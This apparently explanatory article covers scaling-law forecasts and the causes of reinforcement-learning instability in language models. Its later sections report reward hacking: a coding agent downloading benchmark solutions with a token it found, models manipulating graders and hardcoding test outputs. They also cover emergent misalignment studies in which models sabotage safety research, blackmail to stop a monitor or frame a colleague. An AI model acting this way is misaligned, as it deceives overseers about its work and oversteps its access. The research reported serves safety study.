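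Engineers could use a shared curve like this during a run to predict the final loss. If small models' loss after a fifth of training is 1.10 times its final value, a large model with a loss of 2.20 at that point should finish near 2.00. But engineers can't predict it from the curve alone before the run begins.

Marin's engineers fitted a scaling law to small Delphi models and published the loss they expected from the largest one, which has 25 billion parameters and took 300 times as much compute as the runs used for the forecast. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the prediction. In the example above with an exponent of 0.10, an error of that size is equivalent to only about 7% of the compute. *ArchSpace* (2026) fitted scaling laws to several network designs and reported errors below 0.5% at larger compute budgets.

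Publishing a forecast in advance matters because a team that fits its scaling law after the run can adjust it until it matches the result. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes another such test. Marin predicted a loss of 2.252 before launching the run, which trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. According to an automated summary on Backlist, which reposted the announcement, the model beat the forecast, but the summary doesn't give the final loss.

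Marin's next model, a mixture of experts with about 535 billion parameters, has been harder to predict. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) has been checking two forecasts of the model's loss while it trains. Over 14 checkpoints, Marin's official scaling law was off by 0.058 on average, compared with 0.022 for Li and Liu's own forecast.

Their forecast had the advantage of also using five losses from the first 4% of the run itself. Without them, their method missed by 0.079, which was worse than Marin's law. A few early measurements can evidently correct a lot of extrapolation error, but by then the team has already committed to the run. The checkpoints cover only the first 15% of training, so it is too early to judge either forecast of the final loss.

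### Why test scores are harder to predict

Even an accurate loss forecast may be of little use for predicting how well a model will do on a particular task. The loss is an average over many tokens, most of which are unrelated to that task. It also changes smoothly, while test scores often depend on thresholds.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer 0.30. If training raises the right answer to 0.25 and the wrong answer stays at 0.30, the model has improved a lot but still gets the question wrong. At 0.31, it gets the question right. Marin saw this in the Delphi models, whose accuracy stayed near chance below about $10^{21}$ operations of training compute while the underlying probabilities improved steadily.

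Longer answers magnify small differences. If a model must get 20 tokens in a row right, with the same chance $p$ each time, it succeeds with probability $p^{20}$:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss on these tokens could therefore mean a threefold error in the predicted score.

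Marin gets around the thresholds by first predicting the probability of the correct answer, then converting it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. This works only if probability and accuracy have the same relationship in the new model as in those models. Averaging over several tests also helps. Li and Liu used results from smaller models to predict the average score on ten benchmarks for models of 750 million to 1 billion parameters, and their predictions were off by 1.6 percentage points on average. They still underestimated the best of the 1-billion-parameter models.

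### Meta's delayed Behemoth

Meta planned Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters, as the largest of its Llama 4 models. In May 2025, the news site PYMNTS relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta, having already delayed the release from April, had now postponed it from the summer to the autumn or later. Unnamed people familiar with the work said that training difficulties had held the model back and that it wasn't improving enough to justify a June release. Senior leaders were reportedly frustrated with the team and considering changes to its management.

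Meta had publicly claimed that Behemoth beat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on certain tests. It had not answered PYMNTS's request for comment when the article appeared, so the account of the training trouble comes from the unnamed sources. It was not yet clear whether Meta would release the model.

"Training difficulties" could mean an unstable run, settings that didn't carry over from smaller models, or a finished model that fell short of expectations. The reported lack of improvement fits all three, so Behemoth is weak evidence that extrapolation in particular failed.

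## Why does reinforcement learning on language models become unstable?

Reinforcement learning can break down even if pre-training went well and the reward measures the right thing, because the model learns from answers it generates itself. Unlike in pre-training, a bad update changes the data in the next batch, so a small error can grow from one update to the next.

### The loop

In each round, the model answers the same question several times and learns from the better answers. Many teams do this with a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against the others in its group. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

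$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the group gives the model nothing to learn from, and *K2-Horizon* discards it.

GRPO then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to increase

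$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The ratio $w$ is the probability the current model gives a token divided by its probability before the updates on this batch. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token that starts at a probability of 0.50, the objective stops increasing once the probability rises to 0.60 in a good answer or falls to 0.40 in a bad one.

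Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even those in wrong turns on the way to a correct result. False scores add more noise. In the example above, if one of the two correct answers scored 0 because its software environment crashed, its advantage would fall from 1.73 to −0.38, and the update would make a correct answer less likely. The K2 Team therefore drops the whole group when any attempt fails for technical reasons. Dropping only the failed attempt would skew the comparison, because long attempts crash more often.

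### When the model stops exploring

A model can only learn from differences between its answers. Researchers track how varied its choices are with the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

In entropy collapse, the entropy of the model's token probabilities falls to a very low level during training. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. As entropy collapses, the answers in a group become nearly identical and earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and learning stops.

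The K2 Team's recipe for mathematics caused entropy collapse when they applied it to a late mid-training checkpoint of their 0.9B model, and performance got worse. They solved the problem by alternating subjects, in the order mathematics, coding, mathematics, coding. Mathematics scores improved again after the coding stage. They don't compare this with other remedies, so it is unclear whether coding in particular helped or any change of task would have.

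*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A likely token is sampled often, and each time it appears in a good answer, the update makes it more likely.

Chance alone can also lower entropy. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers a probability of 0.5 each. Sampling noise might move the first answer's probability to 0.6 or 0.4. Its average is still 0.5, but in both cases the entropy has dropped from 0.693 to 0.673. A later step can raise the entropy again, but on average it keeps falling. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for training in which every answer earns the same reward, under a condition on how entropy varies with the parameters. The result holds even if every reward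 is −1, which one might expect to spread the probabilities out.

A common remedy for entropy collapse is to add a small entropy bonus to the objective, as the K2 Team did for two of the five specialists of their 375B model. Another is to raise the upper clipping limit, for example to 0.28, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) also lists penalties for drifting from a reference model and methods that balance good and bad answers. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choice more random, only delays the collapse, according to *STARE* (2026).

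Performance can improve without a fall in entropy, according to newer analyses cited in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), although researchers long regarded that fall as a necessary tradeoff for higher rewards. Falling entropy isn't always harmful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that it can mean the model has dropped its errors or has lost some of its correct ways to solve a problem, and overall entropy doesn't show which has happened.

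Counting solved problems over many attempts is more informative. While training the 375B model's specialist for office-type work, the K2 Team took 32 samples per task. The success rate of a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of tasks solved in at least one of the 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain came from more reliably solving tasks the specialist could already solve, but it had also begun to solve some it had not solved before.

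### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

The formulas above assume that the model being trained also generated the answers. In practice, teams use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, partly because they add numbers in a different order. For example, in BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 because 257 rounds down to 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

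Small differences matter because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If the trainer gives every token a probability 1% higher than the generator does, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer is

$$1.01^{1000}\approx 21{,}000$$

This is the worst case. If the errors were equally likely to be 1% up or 1% down, most would cancel, and the ratio would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4.

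Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, use the same product to explain when token-by-token training works. For small errors $\delta_t$,

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

and optimising token by token is then close to optimising the reward for whole answers. With 1,000 errors of 1% in the same direction, the right-hand side is 11 rather than 21,000, so the approximation no longer holds.

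The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each contribution to the gradient by the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. Using a single ratio for the whole answer corrects the bias, but the ratio varies so much that a few answers can dominate an update. Separate ratios for each token vary less but leave some bias. Teams usually also cap the ratio (truncated importance sampling) or discard answers whose ratio exceeds a limit (masked importance sampling).

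### More precision or a better correction?

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that it is simpler to reduce the rounding errors. FP16 uses as much memory as BF16 but has 10 mantissa bits instead of 7, so its numbers are spaced eight times more finely. In their measurements, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

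They compared the remedies on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved 20 to 80% of the time. A sound method should therefore raise its accuracy on these problems close to 100%. They ran the tests in two software frameworks, and the table gives both results where they differ.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
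| GRPO | BF16 | 73% / 84% | yes |
| GRPO with capped ratios per token | BF16 | 82% / 88% | yes |
| GRPO with masked ratios per answer | BF16 | 95% | no |
| Plain policy gradient with importance sampling | FP16 | 99% | no |

The masked method learned slowly and scored 34% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 39% with FP16. Qi and colleagues think this is partly because the method tunes the parameters for the trainer's probabilities, while users receive answers from the generator. Corrections of this kind need an extra calculation that adds about 25% to the computation required for training. The choice of algorithm made almost no difference with FP16.

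Higher precision stabilizes training because it makes the training and generation engines match more closely, not because it improves the model's answers. Before any training, the model scored about the same in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Training in BF16 while generating in FP32 was also stable, but generation took nearly three times as long.

FP16 also helped in models with 3 and 14 billion parameters and in a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. But FP16 can only represent numbers up to about 65,000, a far lower limit than BF16's, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that extremely large models might exceed it.

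DeepSeek used a more laborious method to make the engines agree. *DeepSeek-V4* describes low-level routines that give bit-for-bit identical results in training and generation. The generator uses expert parameters rounded to four bits, and the trainer rounds them the same way before computing gradients. Qi and colleagues doubt that such hand-built solutions carry over easily to other models and frameworks.

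### Different experts for the same token

A mixture-of-experts model makes the mismatch worse, because a rounding error can change which expert processes a token.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 math problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They then ran the same text through the training program. About 10% of the routing decisions differed from those made during generation, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

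Rollout Routing Replay (R3) addresses this mismatch by recording the experts chosen during generation and making the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes the weights on the experts' outputs from its own router scores, so the router can keep learning. R3 halved the average difference between the generation and training engines' probabilities, bringing it close to that of an 8-billion-parameter model without experts. It added 3.45% to the time per token.

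Ma and colleagues also compared R3 with GSPO, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team that replaces the token ratios in GRPO with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The exponent turns the product into an average, so a 1% increase in the probability of each of 1,000 tokens gives a ratio of 1.01 rather than about 21,000. One token that switches experts has little effect on this average. GSPO doesn't use the generator's probabilities, but it lasted longer than the token-level correction in the 1.5B tests.

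Each score below is the best average over four mathematics benchmarks in runs of up to 180 steps. "Fine-tuned" and "base" are two starting versions of the 30B model.

| Method | Fine-tuned, 8 updates per batch | Fine-tuned, 1 update per batch | Base, 1 update per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.8, collapsed at step 120 | 62.2, collapsed at step 60 | 61.7, collapsed at step 105 |
| GSPO | 66.8 | – | – |
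| GRPO with capped token ratios | – | 66.2, collapsed at step 105 | 69.2 |
| GRPO with R3 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| GSPO with R3 | 69.0 | – | – |
| GRPO with capped token ratios and R3 | – | 70.1 | 69.2 |

R3 prevented every collapse, and adding capped ratios to it made the scores slightly worse. Its lead over GSPO was small.

The mismatch also grew before training collapsed, so it is worth plotting during a run. In the fine-tuned GRPO run that collapsed at step 60, the two engines' probabilities came to differ by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With R3, that share stayed below 0.01%. Qi and colleagues likewise saw the mismatch grow before each collapse.

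Routing replay looked less helpful in other tests. Zheng and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours to test a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. When they made one update per batch, plain policy gradient with importance sampling was the most stable method. Replay was essential only when they split a batch into several updates, and it had to be combined with clipping. They also warn that replay changes what the trainer optimises, because the current router might have chosen different experts than the ones replayed.

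This conflicts with Ma and colleagues' result for the fine-tuned model, where importance sampling failed with one update per batch and R3 didn't. But importance sampling didn't fail when they started from the base model, so the starting point or the settings may explain the disagreement.

*PR2* (2026) reports that recorded routes become outdated after a few updates on the same batch, and proposes training a small predictor of how the routing will change. With this method, the 30B base model scored 40.3% on AIME 2024, compared with about 31% for GSPO and 28% for ordinary replay. Ordinary replay scored lower than GSPO here but slightly higher in Ma and colleagues' test. The two papers may have tested different versions of replay, since some versions record the trainer's routes rather than the generator's.

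FP16 and replay could complement each other, but Ma and colleagues left FP16 out of their main comparison, and Qi and colleagues left out replay. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that better precision reduces rounding errors but doesn't ensure that the routers choose the same experts. The use of R3 also varies in practice. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a highly configurable training framework, includes several recipes with R3 on, but its reference run for the large model GLM-5.2 leaves it off.

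### Training on old answers

Answers also go out of date when the trainer updates the model before they are finished. A software agent may need many minutes for one task and a few seconds for another, and if the trainer waits for the slowest attempt, most of the generating chips sit idle. The K2 Team therefore lets generation continue during updates. Unfinished attempts continue with the new parameters, so different parts of one answer can come from different versions of the model. The team computes the ratio for each token using the version that generated it, caps the ratio at 2 and discards attempts in which any token is more than five versions old.

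Training with this kind of per-token correction collapsed in the 1.5B tests and in one of the 30B runs. The K2 Team's runs may have been too short to collapse. The search specialist trained for about 40 steps and the tool-use specialist for about 100, whereas the capped-ratio run on the fine-tuned 30B model collapsed at step 105 with the same number of answers per batch.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a correction for rounding errors also works for answers generated by an older version of the model. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. One generator stored up-to-date parameters in FP8. Another used BF16 but kept its initial parameters throughout, making them much more out of date than a limit of five versions would allow. When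 the generator had neither problem, the model's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%.

| Correction | Accuracy with FP8 generator | Accuracy with outdated generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Clipping (PPO) | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling with centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

When the generator and trainer assign different probabilities to tokens, rewarding every possible next token equally pulls the trainer's probabilities towards the generator's, regardless of which token is better. This would have no effect on average if the two agreed. Score centering subtracts the average pull. It was the best correction for FP8 but a poor one for old answers.

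Li and colleagues explain the difference by following both errors over time. The rounding error stays about the same size throughout training, so subtracting a fixed bias works well. The error from old answers comes from the updates. A biased update moves the trainer further from the generator, which makes the next update more biased.

Importance sampling slows this process only while the ratios $w$ are fairly even. The effective sample size measures how even they are:

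$$n_\text{eff}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one of 100 samples has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size, $n_\text{eff}$, is about 4, so 96% of the data is in effect wasted. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance sampling began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. Li and colleagues therefore send fresh parameters to the generator when it drops below that threshold. This prevented collapses in the 1.7B model. In the 0.6B model, their full method reached 31.7%, no better than importance sampling with centering.

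Clipping failed completely with the outdated generator, although Marek and Ryabinin had reported earlier in 2026 that it works with old answers. Li and colleagues trace the conflict to which model the ratio is measured against. They measured it against the trainer as it was just before each batch, so clipping limited each step but not the total distance from the outdated generator. Two teams that both report using PPO can therefore get opposite results.

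### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Even with fresh answers and matching engines, a gradient estimated from a few samples is noisy. DeepSeek met this problem when combining its specialists into one model. Instead of a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, the company used on-policy distillation. The combined model, or student, writes an answer, and a specialist, or teacher, supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces a weighted sum of the differences between the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teachers $\pi_{E_k}$:

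$$L(\theta)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,D_\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_k}),\qquad D_\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Estimating $D_\text{KL}$ from only the token the student sampled takes little compute. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The exact $D_\text{KL}$ is 0.027, but the estimate is 0.15, −0.41 or 0, depending on the token. The estimate is right on average, but a single one can be many times too large or have the wrong sign.

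According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this noise often makes training unstable, so its engineers compute the sum over the whole vocabulary. Storing the probabilities of more than 100,000 tokens from each of more than ten teachers would take too much space. The software instead stores only each teacher's last internal vector at each position and recalculates the probabilities when they are needed to train the student.

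Using the whole vocabulary removes the noise that comes from sampling one token at each position, but the student still writes the text. If the student is much weaker than the teacher, it may write passages the teacher would never produce, and the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide there. Huang and colleagues show that the single-token version has less gradient noise than ordinary training on the teacher's answers when the two models are similar, but can have far more when they are very different. DeepSeek first gives each specialist teacher its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so how much the student initially differs from its teachers depends on how much that training changed them.

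The K2 Team used on-policy distillation for their 0.9B model but merged the parameters of their 375B specialists instead. Merging took a few minutes and involved no further training. The score on a banking task fell from the specialist's 24.0% to 19.5% after merging, while the score on a web-search test rose from 62.5% to 68.1%. DeepSeek says distillation avoids the losses that merging often causes, but neither team has published a test of both methods on the same specialists.

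## How does training teach a model the wrong behaviour?

A model can learn behaviour its developers never wanted even when its training run shows a smooth loss curve, matching engines and a steadily rising reward. This happens when the reward measures something slightly different from the goal. The problem is hard to spot in the logs because a rising reward is also what engineers hope to see.

### A reward that stands in for the goal

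No formula captures "helpful" or "correct", so developers train on a proxy reward, a score that software can compute and that usually rises when the model does better. For code, the proxy is often whether a set of tests passes. For conversation, it is often the output of a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this reliance on proxies as a weakness common to the main post-training methods, since every proxy only approximates what people want. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Other papers use "specification gaming" or "reward gaming" for the same thing or something close to it.

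The gap between proxy and goal can widen as training pushes harder on the proxy. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem in 0.1% of its attempts. In another 1% it cheats, for instance by ending the program before the tests run, and the remaining attempts fail. Many teams limit how far the model $\pi$ may drift from its starting point $\pi_0$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

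This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If passing answers get a reward of 1 and failing ones 0, ideal training multiplies the probability of every passing answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

| Multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ | Tests pass | Problem really solved | Gap (points) |
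|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 53% | 5% | 48 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 9% | 90 |

Cheats and solutions both pass the tests, so cheats stay ten times as common as solutions. Training has still improved the model, which now solves the problem in 9% of attempts, but the pass rate greatly exaggerates the improvement. On an easier problem that the model solves honestly 20% of the time before training, the same initial 1% of cheating would grow to only about 5% of answers. So the danger is greatest on hard problems, and on impossible ones only cheating earns a reward.

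This gap is hard to measure because checking the true result often takes a lot of work. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, avoided this problem by using arithmetic puzzles in which the model could also tamper with the test code. Software could check separately whether the tests passed and whether the arithmetic was right. Models learned to hack the tests from fine-tuning data in which as little as 1% of the examples contained hacks. The hacking reappeared during reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it beyond the original puzzles. Developers who fix a grader may therefore also need to remove hacks from the fine-tuning data.

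### Why guessing pays

Language models often state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training produces them and that the usual way of scoring answers makes them persist.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing a true statement with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. It proves that a pre-trained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that task. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

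Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p-c\,(1-p)$$

Most tests have no penalty, so $c=0$, and guessing at 30% confidence earns 0.3 on average against 0 for abstaining. With a penalty of 3, the same guess earns $0.3-2.1=-1.8$. Guessing then pays only above 75% confidence. For any threshold $t$, the matching penalty is $t/(1-t)$. (The paper's text pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

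These small differences decide which model looks better. Imagine two models that both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance on each of the others:

| Scoring | Always answers | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72 | 60 |
| Penalty of 3 | −12 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The same scoring is common in reinforcement learning. In the earlier GRPO example, where two of eight answers were correct, an honest "I don't know" would have had an advantage of −0.58, the same as an invented answer.

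One proposal is for the benchmarks that developers already care about to penalise wrong answers and state a confidence threshold in each question. A single model could then do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds the one stated.

This account has gaps. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but don't separate them empirically. If a model has no usable signal that it lacks a fact, changing the scoring won't help much. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that models also repeat common human misconceptions, so a wrong answer isn't always a guess. A model that is 95% confident of a misconception would expect to earn 0.8 points even with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, so it would still answer. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge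 that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since a biography can contain one small error or ten serious ones.

Penalties can also teach a model to abstain every time. Every response then earns 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from and can't teach the model to answer questions it could now get right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a collapse in this kind of training and proposes a fix.

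Still, there is some direct evidence for the role of incentives. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewarding models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Rewarding abstention is mathematically equivalent to penalising errors. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and 0 for an error sets the same 75% confidence threshold for answering as a 3-point penalty for errors. The right reward is hard to choose, because too small a reward leaves the model guessing and too large a reward produces a model that rarely answers.

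### Passing the tests without doing the task

Coding agents have more ways to cheat than a model answering quiz questions, because they can read files, run programs and sometimes use the internet. The *K2-Horizon* team audited their released 375B model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal. The model attempted each task eight times and passed in 500 of the 712 attempts. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the record of each pass alongside the task and a reference solution. It flagged 24 passes as reward hacking:

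| What the agent did | Passes |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the task's set-up files | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the original project's public code | 5 |
| Used correct results visible in files the task provided | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
| Manipulated the grader | 2 |

Counting these as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. In one attempt, the agent opened a damaged database, which deleted the encrypted log it was supposed to recover. It then found a GitHub access token, located the task in the benchmark's public repository and downloaded what it needed. It still carried out the recovery procedure, but it couldn't have succeeded without the download.

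All 24 hacks came from 10 tasks, which suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on whether a task's answer is easy to find. Some of the flagged cases are debatable, since a human programmer might reasonably look up an existing fix. The audit covers only the finished model, so it can't show which stage of training taught this behaviour.

In its August 2026 report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI found that cheating had earned rewards and become more common over the relevant training runs. OpenAI said it had patched most of the hacks it knew of, but some still slipped through.

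### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

The size of the effect depended strongly on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the rate as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen as interesting, but 6% on the 48 they had fixed in advance.

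Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then asked it to complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that the speaker threatened the person with a gun.

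GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both runs. Three others showed it in one of the two runs.

In most cases the models learned the coding task before the misbehaviour appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference in misbehaviour between the insecure and secure versions. By that checkpoint, the model had learned at least 90% of the task in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. They couldn't save checkpoints of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of its task performance.

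Stopping early therefore sacrifices little task performance, provided that developers test for the problem during fine-tuning. The model may still have changed by an amount too small to reach statistical significance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by changing the learning schedule instead. They found no strong run that produced a better-behaved model at a similar or lower training loss. The two results are compatible if the misbehaviour appears during the last part of the fall in loss, after the model has learned most of the task.

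The starting model also matters. Zhang and Weckauff's team could use the internal activations that particular questions produced before fine-tuning to predict how the fine-tuned model would score on them. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. One proposal is that many kinds of bad behaviour share a direction in the model's internal representations, so an update that strengthens one kind also strengthens the others.

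### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Reward hacking can have the same broad effects. In an experiment reported in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its earlier training. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, on tasks where those hacks worked. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

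The most reliable countermeasure was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to hack, but it doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that the model learns from pre-training text to associate cheating with bad character. If the prompt permits the hack, it no longer counts as cheating, so rewarding it doesn't reinforce the traits that usually accompany cheating.

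Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt described two hacks: exiting the program before the tests ran and hardcoding the expected outputs. They then averaged ten measures of the trained model's misalignment. Eight came from an automated auditor that drew the model into varied conversations. The other two came from staged scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague to gain a larger role.

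Across five runs, the models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompts, scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to hack. Fixing the environment so that the hacks no longer worked also kept scores from rising, which is the clearest case here of a better grader solving the problem.

Researchers also tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every model that had hacked without the documents. Developers relying on the model's stated views would have expected it to score better than those models.

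Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models usually learned to hack, but the average misalignment rate ranged from 2.3% to 14.8% across the 12 hacking runs with listed scores. Much of the misalignment came from a single scenario, framing a colleague, where the rate reached 71% in one run.

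They also found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. Misalignment in the two staged scenarios was highest with these prompts, but they tested each prompt in only one run, on the 7-billion-parameter model, so this could be chance. They had also replaced the original graders, which sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment, with a stricter grader. The disagreement could therefore come from the models, the training or the scoring.

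A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't fully solve the problem either. Golechha and colleagues found that models learned to hack faster with a weaker penalty. But in two runs of 7B models that differed only in this penalty, both models hacked at similar rates, and the one with the stronger penalty more often wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did. In several long runs, the reward fell to almost zero and the hacking then came back more firmly than before, for reasons nobody has explained.

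Countermeasures that seem to work may only hide the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein note that targeted prompts can bring back behaviour that inoculation suppressed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common interventions can leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could miss it.

### Skills that disappear

Post-training can also damage abilities that a model already had. All its skills share the same parameters, so an update that improves one skill may harm another. If the training data doesn't include the harmed skill, the reward won't correct the damage.

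Developers find such losses by running the same test on successive checkpoints. The K2 Team did this with Terminal-Bench, where the harness rejects any response that isn't in the required format:

| Checkpoint of the 375B model | Tasks passed | Rejected responses per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| End of mid-training | 37.8% | 1.49 |
| After reinforcement learning and merging | 46.1% | 3.26 |
| Released model, after fine-tuning | 70.2% | 0.11 |

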